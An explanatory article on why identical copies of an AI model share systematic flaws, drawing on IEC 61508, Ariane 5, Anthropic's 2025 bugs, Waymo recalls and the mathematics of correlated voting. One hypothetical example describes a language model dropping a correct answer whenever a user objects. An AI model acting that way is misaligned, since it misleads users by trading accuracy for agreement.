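# Systematic failure across all deployed copies of one AI model

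## Why do identical copies not protect against a systematic failure?

The AI models behind today's chatbots and software agents consist of weights, which are numbers that training adjusts until the model does its tasks well. A company that offers a model to the public loads the same weights onto many machines, and each running instance is a copy of the model. The copies work at the same time on different tasks for different people, but any flaw that training put in the weights is in all of them.

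Safety engineers call a failure systematic if it follows deterministically from a cause in a product's design or manufacture, and if only a change to that cause removes it. Their rules don't count a second unit with the same fault as added protection. This matters for AI because much reasoning about AI safety relies on counting copies. One copy might check another's work, a user might ask the model the same question ten times and take the most common answer, or a developer might point to a year of operation across many copies without an accident. These measures are very useful if copies fail separately, but perhaps of very little use otherwise.

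### Random and systematic failures

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with equipment that must act when danger arises, such as a circuit that shuts a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the field's basic standard, IEC 61508, in seven parts. Part 4 contains the definitions, which classify failures by their cause.

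A random hardware failure occurs at a random time and results from "one or more of the possible degradation mechanisms in the hardware", in the standard wording that The Petro Solutions' *Functional Safety Glossary* reproduces. For example, a contact corrodes or a capacitor dries out. Nobody can tell when a given part will fail, but an engineer who has observed enough parts of the same type can estimate how often they fail. IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, an entry in a drilling industry glossary, makes the same distinction. A single failure is unpredictable, but the failure rate may well be predictable, and engineers can then calculate with probabilities.

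Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, cites ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, which defines a systematic failure as one with a certain cause that only a change to the design, the documentation or some other relevant factor can eliminate. Repairing the product or replacing it with another from the same production line does not remove that cause. The fault is the defect itself, which may be present in a product for years without effect. The failure occurs when something in the input or the surroundings, called the trigger, activates the defect.

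Software has only systematic faults. Carrone (2016) explains in *Controls and Machine Protection Systems*, a paper on protecting the particle accelerator at the SLAC laboratory in California, that software does not wear out, so any fault in it has been there since someone specified or wrote it. A software failure can still look random. Khlaaf gives the example of a race condition, a bug in which two threads of a program wrongly access the same variable at the same time. Because the failure depends on precise timing, it may occur once in a month of operation and then not again for weeks. Its cause, however, remains in the code until a programmer changes it.

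According to Carrone, engineers used to assume, often without saying so, that a system was safe if it was reliable, and they calculated its reliability by adding up the random failure rates of its components. Software has no such rate to add. IEC 61508 therefore treats random hardware failures and systematic faults differently. It defines four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4 (the most demanding), and each level sets a target for the probability of dangerous failure. Engineers show by calculation that random hardware failures stay within the target. They can't do this for systematic faults, which have no known rate, so the level instead sets how rigorous the development process must be, and the standard includes tables of methods suited to each level.

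### When the chances of failure multiply

The usual defence against wear is redundancy, which means having more than one part that can do a job, so the job still gets done when one fails. The parts may all work at once, or a spare may stand by until a switch brings it in. Engineers call each separate path through such a system a channel.

Take two channels, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing when a demand arrives. The probability that both fail is the probability that the first fails, times the probability that the second fails given that the first has:

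P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

If channels fail only through wear, and wear in channel A is unrelated to wear in channel B, then A's failure doesn't change the probability that B fails. That probability is still 1 in 1,000, so the probability that both fail is 1 in 1,000,000. Adding a second cheap channel makes the system a thousand times less likely to fail, which is why duplication is so common in aircraft and chemical plants.

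If the channels never wear out and the 1 in 1,000 comes from a design fault, the figure is the fraction of demands that trigger the fault. A channel always responds in the same way to the same conditions, so a second channel of the same design, given the same demand, will fail whenever the first does. P(B given A) is 1, and the probability of losing both is 1 in 1,000, the same as with one channel. Ten identical channels would do no better. Multiplying the probabilities for two channels would give 1 in 1,000,000, which understates the risk by a factor of a thousand.

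Real equipment lies between these extremes. If 1 per cent of each channel's failures come from shared causes and the rest are independent, the shared causes alone defeat both channels once in 100,000 demands. Coincidental independent failures add about one in a million, so the total is roughly 1 in 91,000. That is eleven times the rate given by simply multiplying the two channels' failure rates, and most of it comes from the shared causes. Engineers call the failure of several redundant parts from one shared cause a common-cause failure. The cause can be a design fault, but a flood or botched maintenance can also take out two channels. Carrone writes that such failures usually dominate in systems with redundancy. Part 6 of the standard, as IEC (2010) summarises it, has an annex with a method for quantifying common-cause failures, but only those related to hardware.

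There is also a limit on how low a target engineers may set. In the draft of Part 4 that IEC (2025) circulated for voting, the lowest target for a single safety-related system that acts only on rare demands is a 1 in 100,000 probability of dangerous failure. According to a note in the draft, a single system may well have several channels. The draft allows that simple designs can sometimes achieve a lower probability. For a complex system, the textbook sum's result of 1 in 1,000,000 is a tenth of the lowest target, however many channels the system has.

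The remedy for shared design faults is diversity, which is redundancy built from parts that differ in design. According to Carrone, diverse systems are less vulnerable to common causes of failure than systems of identical parts. Researchers have tested how much less vulnerable they are in experiments with independently written programs.

### What the standard allows when parts are combined

Nobody can calculate a rate for systematic faults, so the second edition of IEC 61508 (2010) gives each element of a system a systematic capability, from SC 1 to SC 4. The grade expresses how confident engineers can be that the element is free enough of systematic faults for a safety function at the corresponding SIL, provided that they install it as its manual directs. Silmetric's *Systematic Capability for Elements* (2014), a talk for manufacturers, presents this as a requirement in addition to the more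 familiar one on reliability figures, so a valve controller that rarely fails from wear still needs a sufficient SC.

Under clause 7.4.3 of Part 2, quoted in substance in Kenexis' *Systematic safety integrity*, a designer may count a pair of grade N elements as SC N+1 if they meet two conditions. First, a systematic fault in one element must not make the safety function fail by itself, but only "in combination with a second systematic fault" of the other. Second, the designer must show, with an analysis of common-cause failures, that the elements are sufficiently independent in both their design and how they are applied. IEC 61511, the companion standard for process plants, has the same rule in clause 11.5.2.5. Ricque (2013) raised that clause for discussion on a mailing list of safety engineers in *HFT and systematic capability in IEC 61508 and IEC 61511*.

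Identical copies fail both conditions. The condition about a second fault is the more telling one. Two copies of one program share the same fault, so both can fail without two separate faults having to coincide, and whatever triggers the fault in one copy triggers it in the other. An analysis of common causes also could not find the copies independent in design, since they have the same design.

Even when a designer meets the conditions and the designs differ, the standard gives little credit for protection against design faults. Microchip's *Rationale*, written for the chip maker's customers, explains that combining elements of systematic capability (SC) N can give at most SC N+1, and that this step works only once, so adding more elements cannot raise SC 1 to SC 3. Its strategies for making hardware sufficiently independent begin with functional diversity. Adjacent safety integrity levels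 differ by a factor of ten in target failure probability, so two independent elements earn one tenfold step for systematic faults, compared with the factor of a thousand calculated for random hardware failures.

Some engineers apply a stricter test than "sufficient" independence. In lecture slides on safety systems, Rausand, of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, counts a layer of protection as independent only if it has been shown to have no potential for common-cause failure with any other layer. Two copies of the same software could not pass that test either.

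A third edition of the standard is expected in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*, so the 2010 edition is still in force. The final draft of Part 4 was registered for approval on 1 June 2026, according to the record that IEC shares with national standards bodies, and voting on it closes on 13 November 2026. For Part 2, the list of significant changes from IEC (2026) includes new requirements on common-cause failures and a clearer separation between the SIL that a function needs and the SC that an element has achieved. The list doesn't include any change to the rule on combining elements. In Part 4, IEC (2026) adds definitions for the initiators of common causes and for the coupling that spreads them from one channel to another.

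The new edition also covers AI, but only to a limited extent. Part 4 defines three "software technology classes" for AI. A draft of Part 1 that BSI, the British standards body, released for comment applies IEC 61508 on its own to class I, and to class II only together with a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. According to IEC (2026), the AI requirements in Part 1 itself cover only hazard and risk analysis, and Part 1 refers to outside guidance for the rest.

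### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996, the European launcher Ariane 5 veered off course, broke up and exploded on its first flight, about 40 seconds into the flight sequence. The two units that caused the loss were in good working order. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the inquiry board's report, describes what happened.

The launcher measured its attitude and movement with an inertial reference system, a box containing gyroscopes, accelerometers and its own computer. A separate on-board computer used its data to steer the engine nozzles. For reliability, the launcher carried two of these boxes, with identical hardware and software. One was active while the other ran in parallel as a standby, and the on-board computer would switch to the standby immediately if the active unit failed.

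The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One part of it aligned the unit before launch and had no use after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds into the flight. On Ariane 4, if a countdown stopped in its last seconds, this let the crew restart it without another alignment of 45 minutes or more. They had used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently and did not need the feature, but the project kept it for commonality with Ariane 4.

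The alignment routine calculated a value called horizontal bias, which depends on the launcher's horizontal velocity, and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. The engineers knew that such conversions could overflow, and had found seven variables at risk and protected four. They left the other three, including horizontal bias, unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload under 80 per cent and partly because they reasoned that these values were physically limited or had a wide margin. Horizontal bias did stay within the limit on Ariane 4. But Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the specification for the unit.

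At 36.7 seconds after the start of main engine ignition, about 30 seconds after lift-off, the horizontal bias value in the backup unit became too large for the integer it was being converted to. The conversion raised an error, and the unit's computer shut down. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit shut down for the same reason. The on-board computer could not switch to the backup, which had already shut down in the previous 72-millisecond data cycle. The active unit had meanwhile sent a diagnostic bit pattern, which the on-board computer treated as flight data. It swung the nozzles to their limit to correct a deviation that had never occurred. The launcher turned to an angle of more than 20 degrees to the airflow, and the boosters tore away from the main stage, which triggered the self-destruct system.

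Carrone's retelling reverses the order, with the first computer handing control to its twin before the twin fails. The board's order is the one to follow, since investigators recovered both units from the swamp near the launch pad and read out their memories. It also makes the point more clearly, because in it the backup was never ready to take over at any stage of the sequence.

Afterwards the board had the unit's software run on a computer with the flight's actual trajectory, and this reproduced the same chain of events. A failure caused by a worn part would have been very unlikely to recur in this test. The software fault occurred whenever its trigger did, and on this trajectory every unit with the software would have met that trigger within the first 40 seconds, so a third identical unit would have shut down with the other two.

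The board criticized the instruction to shut down the processor after any exception (any error the software detected while running), not the duplication itself. Restarting in flight was not feasible, so a shutdown meant losing the unit. The board traced this instruction to a culture in the Ariane programme "of only addressing random hardware failures". If an exception always means that a component has broken, such as a worn-out gyroscope, it is rational to turn that unit off and rely on the spare. Here the exception came from a design error that the spare also had, so the instruction switched off two healthy units. The supplier had followed its specification. The board wanted engineers to assume instead that all critical software on the launcher is faulty until the best available methods show that it is correct. It also asked the programme to reconsider which components count as critical,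 taking software failures and single points of failure into account.

The repairs closely fit the definition of a systematic failure. *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's announcement of the findings, lists plans to turn off the alignment function after lift-off, stop the processor from shutting down on a fault, and test the units on simulated real trajectories. The agency chose to fix the failure by changing the software rather than adding another inertial unit, though it also promised to review how the launcher handled double failures.

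### From flight software to trained models

*Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues, 2022) reports that medical device regulators generally treat a machine learning system as software, even though nobody writes a model's weights by hand. They regard large parts of it as generated from data by other software, the training procedure. On that view, training is another stage at which a design fault can be introduced. Khlaaf argues that safety techniques based on random failure rates suit machine learning models even less than they suit ordinary software, because they cannot uncover the design issues behind systematic failures.

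The claim is that a flaw in a model's weights behaves like the unprotected number conversion in the software of Ariane 5's inertial units. Every copy has the flaw and fails on the same trigger, so adding copies gives no protection until somebody changes the weights. The comparison is weakest when a model's outputs vary. The inertial units failed in the same way whenever they were given the same trajectory, but a model can answer the same input correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. Researchers dispute whether such errors are systematic or random.

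## What do copies of one AI model share?

Whether a model's errors are systematic or random depends partly on what causes them. Some causes are in the weights, which every copy shares. Others come from the text a copy receives or the machine it runs on, and these can differ between copies.

### What the weights carry

The weights contain what a model learned in training and nothing to make up for what it failed to learn. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) traces how such gaps lead to accidents. A limitation in the training data or architecture leaves the trained model with an insufficiency, meaning that it performs too poorly on some inputs. When the model receives such an input, it gives a wrong output, and the system may do something unsafe if later checks don't compensate for the error.

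The simplest insufficiency is a gap in the training data, such as a kind of road sign that never appeared in it. A model still produces an output for such a sign, which depends on the patterns it learned from other examples. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) describes a trained model as a function f from inputs to responses, and the correct mapping as a function g. The model generalizes perfectly if f(x) = g(x) for every input x, including inputs absent from the training data.

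A model misgeneralizes when it learns a pattern that fits the training data but isn't the one its developers intended, and applies that pattern to inputs where the two differ. Suppose developers train a detector for No Entry signs at airports, and every sign in their photographs stands on grass. The detector may learn to look for red against green. It would then find every sign in the training photographs, and in test photographs from the same airports, but every copy of it would miss a sign surrounded by snow.

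Training also gives a model dispositions, which are tendencies to act in a certain way under certain conditions. For example, a language model might drop a correct answer whenever a user objects to it. Every copy of that model would have this disposition, but a copy whose users never object wouldn't show it.

### What differs from copy to copy

Copies of a chatbot rarely receive the same input, which includes the user's question, the conversation so far, and any instructions from the company that offers the service. Copies may also have different tools, such as a web browser, and different memories (notes saved from earlier sessions). Any of these differences can trigger a failure or prevent one. For example, if a copy has a calculator, its users may never notice that the model is bad at long division.

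Two copies may produce different outputs even when they receive the same input. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), a Claude model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and the software then excludes the least likely words and picks one of the rest at random. A different word early in an answer can change everything after it.

Copies can still vary when the random choice of words is turned off. Operators turn it off by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, which should make the software always take the most probable word. In December 2024 Anthropic discovered that its software for Google's TPU chips occasionally dropped that word. The model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, converted some operations to 32 bits. As a result, operations sometimes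 gave different results for which word was most probable, and the software lost the right word. Anthropic also runs Claude on Nvidia's GPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and each type of chip needs its own optimizations, so copies with the same weights run on partly different software.

Every copy of a model has the same flaw, but a copy fails only when it encounters the flaw's trigger. If a model has a million copies and three of them fail today, the other 999,997 have the same flaw but may not have encountered the trigger. If the model samples its words at random, the trigger may only make the failure more likely, so some copies can encounter it and still answer correctly.

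### When only some copies are faulty

One copy's failure also does not show that all copies have the fault. In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic traced the problem to three bugs in the infrastructure that runs the models.

The first bug sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It appeared on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8 per cent of the model's requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 per cent of requests went to the wrong servers. About 30 per cent of those who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. The share of misrouted requests was much lower on other companies' services, peaking at 0.18 per cent on Amazon Bedrock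 and staying below 0.0004 per cent on Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

The second bug was a configuration error on Anthropic's TPU servers, which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. It did not affect customers of Amazon's and Google's services. The third bug was in the TPU compiler. Its effects depended on factors such as which operations ran before it and whether engineers had turned on debugging tools, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

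Redundancy helps against faults like these. If each request has a separate 0.8 per cent chance of reaching the wrong server, two requests will both do so only about once in 15,600 attempts. In the worst hour, when the chance was 16 per cent, both would do so about once in 39. These figures assume that each request is routed independently, but Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so a follow-up request was likely to go to the same server as the one before. A user would therefore have gained little by asking again in the same conversation, but would very probably have reached a properly configured server by asking again through Bedrock. They would still have had to judge which answer was better.

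All three bugs were systematic in the engineers' sense, because they came from code or configuration and ended when Anthropic changed that code or configuration. Redundancy could help because the faults were in parts of the system that only some copies used. Burton also distinguishes insufficiencies in the trained model from hardware and software faults in the platform that runs it, and leaves the platform faults to existing standards such as IEC 61508.

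### Are a model's errors systematic or random?

Safety engineers disagree about what to call errors that come from the weights. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that machine learning is a form of statistical fitting, and that a fitted model has a probability of error. They would therefore count its errors toward the rate of dangerous random failures that a safety integrity level allows. They consider this a key difference from ordinary software. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) likewise calls algorithms based on learning "fundamentally stochastic". It is a white paper from a working group of mostly French aerospace, rail and car companies.

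Braband and Schäbe give the example of a classifier that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measurement X. It calls an object "left" if X is at most some threshold z. If the measurements of the true "left" objects follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, the share that it sorts wrongly is

1 − Φ((z − m) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With the threshold two standard deviations above the mean, the share is 2.3 per cent. This looks like the failure rate of a component. However, a "left" object that measures more than z will be sorted wrongly every time, by every copy of the classifier. The only thing left to chance is which object arrives next.

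Pai, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, makes the same separation in a general formula for the failure probability of a model that always gives the same response to the same input:

P(failure) = sum over all inputs x of 1_f(x) × P(x)

Here P(x) is how often input x occurs, which depends on the environment. The term 1_f(x) is 1 if the model gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right, which depends on the model and is the same for every copy. If the model samples its outputs, the probability that it fails on x replaces the 0 or 1, and copies with the same settings share that too.

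Having shown that the errors are systematic, Pai then models them as random. His example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft gets close to a No Entry sign. A neural network looks for the sign in 12 successive camera images, and the system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six. The safety assessment allows it to miss a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. Pai assumes that the network misses the sign in each image with the same probability p, independently of the other images. The system then fails if there are seven or more misses:

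P(no confirmation) = sum for k = 7 to 12 of C(12, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(12 − k)

C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. The probability reaches the permitted limit when p is about 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin. At that value, the formula gives about 1 failure in 20,000 operations.

Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, because they show the same scene a moment apart. Suppose the network finds nine signs out of ten in all 12 images and misses the tenth in all 12. Its miss rate per image is still 0.1, but the system fails at one sign in ten, about 2,000 times as often as the formula predicts.

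He answers that engineers should use the random model only to set requirements, and should verify the finished system on realistic sequences of correlated images. This is sound as long as they test whether the system confirms each sign over the whole approach to it. The network in the example would pass a test of its miss rate per image but fail this one.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. If one copy receives a stream of unrelated inputs, it is reasonable to describe its errors as random with a fixed rate, at least while the mix of inputs stays the same. Burton warns that failures are not equally likely at every input, so a rate measured on one mix may be badly wrong for another. But even an accurate rate doesn't justify multiplying two copies' error rates to estimate how often both fail on the same input. The copies may also fail together on inputs that are only similar,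 because a model that misclassifies one point in its training data may misclassify a whole set of points close to it, as Braband and Schäbe point out.

### Flaws in whole vehicle fleets

Driverless taxi fleets provide examples of flaws shared across copies of the same software. Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, owns and operates thousands of these taxis in the United States. When it recalls its driving software, it files a report with the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), giving the number of vehicles involved and an estimate of the percentage with the defect. In each of the four recalls described here, Waymo estimated that 100 percent of the vehicles involved had the defect. The driving software contains both trained models and other code, and Waymo did not specify which was at fault, so the recalls are evidence about identical software in general, not model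 weights alone.

The first case is in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024). On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car approaching from behind hit it. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed and injured nobody. Waymo found that its software could wrongly predict the movement of a vehicle towed in this way, and called the situation exceptionally rare. Two independent failures within minutes would have been very unlikely, but because the cars shared a flaw, a second collision became likely once another Waymo car came up behind the same truck.

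A flaw can also persist after a company addresses one of its triggers. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times in April 2026. The company restricted freeway driving until it had put operational measures in place, including better awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again until it could find and address the root causes.

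Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns existing code that became dangerous when something around it changed, as on Ariane 5. The software already had features to keep cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, an update changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. A car that had stopped for a school bus could then wrongly determine that it was in the way and drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

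In the fourth case, from Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an unoccupied car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit and slowed but did not stop. The table gives the figures Waymo reported for all four cases.

| Trigger | Vehicles with the flaw | Reported failures | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickup towed backwards at an angle | 444 | 2 collisions | Software update, 20 December 2023 to 12 January 2024 |
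| School bus stopped with red lights flashing | 3,067 | 12 citations, no collisions | Software update, 5 to 17 November 2025 |
| Flooded lane on a faster road | 3,791 | 1 event | Restrictions on use from 20 April 2026; final remedy still in development on 6 May |
| Freeway construction zone | 3,871 | 6 events in Phoenix, 7 cars in the Bay Area | Software update, 16 to 29 June 2026 |

Two of the 444 cars with the first flaw hit the pickup, but any of the other 442 could have done the same behind that truck. The number of collisions therefore doesn't show how many cars were defective. NHTSA's inquiry into the school bus incidents covered all vehicles in the United States with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, not just those involved in the incidents.

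On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation left about a third of San Francisco without electricity, and traffic signals went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks remote staff to confirm that it may proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage also caused a spike in these requests. A backlog built up, and some cars waited in the road for a reply.

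Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that city officials, citing Waymo's data, counted nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes, and that people had to move more than 60 cars by hand. SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, reports that one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. It also refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this is probably a count of stops, and one car can stop many times. Waymo's fleet was spread over five metropolitan areas. Republic World (2025) reported that the fleet had more than 2,500 vehicles, while the school bus correction had gone to 3,067 cars the month before. It is therefore uncertain how many different cars stalled, or how many in the city were exposed to the problem.

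According to Waymo, the rule about asking for confirmation had worked in smaller outages. It broke down when many cars followed it at once and all depended on the same staff. Each request lengthened the wait for other cars, so a larger fleet would have made the problem worse, whereas in the recalls one car's failure did not make another's more likely. Stanford CIS, a law school centre, noted in a commentary that some robotaxis blocked others, which may be hard to sort out if the operator treats each car as independent. *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (Roy, 2025) reports that Missy Cummings and Philip Koopman, academics who study automated vehicles, want operators to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets exceed a certain size.

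### One repair for every copy

Sameness also has an advantage, because a correction to shared software or weights works in every copy that receives it, whereas replacing a worn bearing fixes only one machine. In less than two weeks, Waymo updated all 3,067 vehicles that had the school bus flaw. After the power cut, it began to give the whole fleet information about regional outages. According to Wang, Waymo's director of product management told city leaders in March 2026 that cars no longer needed to contact remote staff at dark signals during such an outage.

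Somebody first has to find the correction, though. On the day of the flood incident, Waymo barred all its vehicles from driving when and where fast roads were more likely to be flooded. More than two weeks later, it was still developing the final remedy. Restrictions like this are quick to apply and keep the cars away from the trigger, but they don't fix the flaw. As the freeway cases showed, the cars may still encounter the trigger in a slightly different form.

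Updates can also spread new flaws to every copy, as the August 2025 release did. Companies therefore often update in stages, giving only part of the fleet the new version at first. Waymo did this with the school bus correction, and Anthropic normally tests changes on small "canary" groups. Staged updates help only if someone notices the problem in time, and Anthropic's evaluations missed the deterioration that users were reporting in August 2025.

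Waymo could update every car because it owned them all. An AI developer that runs its model only on servers it controls is in a similar position. A developer that has let other people download the weights can publish a corrected model, but it can't make them replace the copies they already have.

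## How much reliability do extra copies add?

Suppose one model has a 5 per cent chance of getting any question wrong each time it is asked, while another always gets the same 5 per cent of questions wrong. An accuracy test gives them the same score. When the first model makes a mistake, another copy will usually answer correctly, but every copy of the second model will repeat its mistakes. Most models lie somewhere in between, so extra copies add some reliability. How much they add depends on how a model's failures are spread over its inputs.

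### The chance that every run fails

Let θ(x) be the share of runs that fail when a model receives input x many times. A system's operational profile describes how often it receives each input. The average of θ(x) over this profile is p, the error rate that an ordinary accuracy test estimates.

Now give the same input to n copies. They have the same weights and settings, so their runs differ only in the random choice of words. For a given x they fail independently, each with probability θ(x), and all n fail with probability θ(x)^n. Nobody knows in advance which input will arrive, so the overall probability is the average over the operational profile:

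P(all n fail) = average of θ(x)^n

The textbook sum for independent channels gives p^n, because it averages first and multiplies afterwards. For two runs the difference is easy to work out. The average of a squared quantity is the square of its average plus its variance, so

P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ)

Var(θ) measures how much the failure probability θ(x) varies from input to input. It can't be negative, so two runs both fail with probability at least p². For n runs, the probability that all fail is the average of θ(x)^n, which is at least p^n by Jensen's inequality. If θ(x) is either 0 or 1 for every input, as it was for Ariane 5's inertial units, then θ(x)^n equals θ(x), and the probability that all n runs fail stays at p however many runs there are.

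The derivation assumes that the runs are independent once the input is fixed. *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* (Nowak, 2025) makes the same assumption and notes that caching or shared randomness could violate it. For example, if a server returns a stored answer instead of generating a new one, a second request adds no reliability, even when θ(x) is small.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, used this form of calculation for programs that different people write separately to the same specification. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* credits them with the first major breakthrough in modelling diversity. In their version, θ(x) is the proportion of programmers in a population whose program would fail on x.

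Two coins can land tails together more often than independent coins would, even if neither affects the other. For example, if two conditions are equally likely, and each coin lands tails 40 per cent of the time under one and 60 per cent under the other, then each coin lands tails half the time overall. If the coins were independent, both would land tails 25 per cent of the time. Because they share the same condition, the probability is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6², or 26 per cent.

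Failures are therefore independent only if θ(x) is the same for practically every input, however low the failure rate is. Eckhardt and Lee worked through an invented example in which no program fails on 98.98 per cent of inputs, and at most 10 per cent of programs fail on each of the other inputs. A single program fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, five programs that vote would fail less than once in a billion inputs, but with the assumed θ(x) it takes 17 programs to reach that rate.

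Copies of a model have one disadvantage compared with separately written programs. A finished program either always fails on an input x or never does, so two particular programs may fail on entirely different inputs and never fail together. Two runs of one model have the same probability θ(x) of failing on x, so the probability that both fail on a randomly chosen input is at least p², where p is the average of θ(x) over inputs.

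### Correlation between runs

Dividing the variance by its largest possible value gives the correlation between two runs on the same input:

ρ = Var(θ) / (p × (1 − p))

The correlation between two runs' correctness on the same question is 0 if θ(x), the chance that a run answers question x correctly, is the same for every question, and 1 if θ(x) is always 0 or 1. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) shows that a tester can estimate this correlation by running the model twice on each question in a test set and counting how often a single run is right and how often both are.

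Correlation limits what a vote can gain from more voters. According to *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026), the share of correct votes among n voters has a variance of

p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) / n

The variance of the average vote shrinks towards zero as n grows if the runs are independent, but levels off at ρ × p × (1 − p) if they are correlated. By this measure, n correlated runs are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) independent ones, which is never more than 1/ρ. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calls this limit the correlation ceiling. At a correlation of 0.1, even a thousand runs are equivalent to fewer than ten independent ones.

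Measured correlations can be much higher than that. In *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three small language models answer school mathematics problems up to 32 times each. The correlation between runs was about 0.45 to 0.59, so 32 runs were worth only 1.7 to 2.1 independent ones. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) also reports strong correlation between repeated judgments of the same item, in every model and prompt condition tested.

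The formula for independent voters was badly wrong on these problems. Qwen2.5-7B was right in 79.2 per cent of single runs, and the formula predicted that a majority of 32 runs would be right 100.0 per cent of the time, but Yu and colleagues observed 81.9 per cent. Mistral-7B was right in less than half of its runs, so the formula predicted that voting would reduce its accuracy to 20.6 per cent, but the actual figure was 42.4 per cent. Voting neither helps nor hurts much when a model tends to repeat the same answer.

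Yu and colleagues let θ(x) vary between questions according to a beta distribution, whose two parameters follow from p and ρ. They fitted it to four runs on half of the questions and predicted the vote of 32 runs on the other half. The predictions were off by 3.3 to 4.8 percentage points, compared with 18 to 24 for the independence formula.

Giving each run a differently structured prompt reduced the correlation by 16 per cent on average across five models and 12 benchmarks. With eight runs, this added the equivalent of only 0.29 of an independent run. The effect on accuracy was small and sometimes negative.

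### The limit of majority voting

If the system needs only one right answer among n and can recognise it, its error rate is the average of θ(x)^n over inputs. Usually it can't recognise the right answer and takes a majority vote instead. As the number of voters grows, the share of wrong votes on an input approaches θ(x), so the vote comes out right if θ(x) is below one half and wrong if it is above. With unlimited voters, the error rate is therefore the share of inputs with θ(x) above one half, plus half the share where it is exactly one half.

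This holds for answers that are simply right or wrong. On questions with many possible wrong answers, the wrong votes may be split among them, so the right answer can win with less than half the votes. Yu and colleagues show that taking the most common answer is then at least as accurate as requiring a majority.

A model with p = 5 per cent could fail in 5 per cent of runs on every input, in which case 13 voters would produce a wrong majority about once in a million inputs. It could instead always fail on 1 per cent of inputs and fail in 4.04 per cent of runs on the rest. Its error rate would still be 5 per cent, because 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.0404 is 0.05. The variance of θ(x) would be about 0.0091, and dividing by 0.05 × 0.95 gives a correlation of 0.19. Thirteen voters would then err on 1 per cent of inputs, ten thousand times as often as independent voters, and adding more voters could not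 reduce the error rate below 1 per cent.

Three voters reduce the total error from 5 per cent to about 1.5 per cent, and five reduce it to about 1.06 per cent. Almost all the errors that remain with five voters are on inputs that always fail.

The error rate p and the correlation ρ are easy to measure, but together they don't fully determine how well voting works. The last three patterns in this table have the same error rate and the same correlation, yet voting does not work equally well for all three.

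| Pattern of failures | ρ | Error of one run | Error of 13 voters | Error of unlimited voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every input fails in 5% of runs | 0 | 5% | 0.0001% | 0 |
| 1% of inputs always fail; the rest fail in 4.04% of runs | 0.19 | 5% | 1.0% | 1% |
| 21.5% of inputs fail in 23.2% of runs; the rest never fail | 0.19 | 5% | 0.35% | 0 |
| 4.3% of inputs fail in just over half of runs; the rest fail in 3.0% of runs | 0.19 | 5% | 2.2% | 4.3% |

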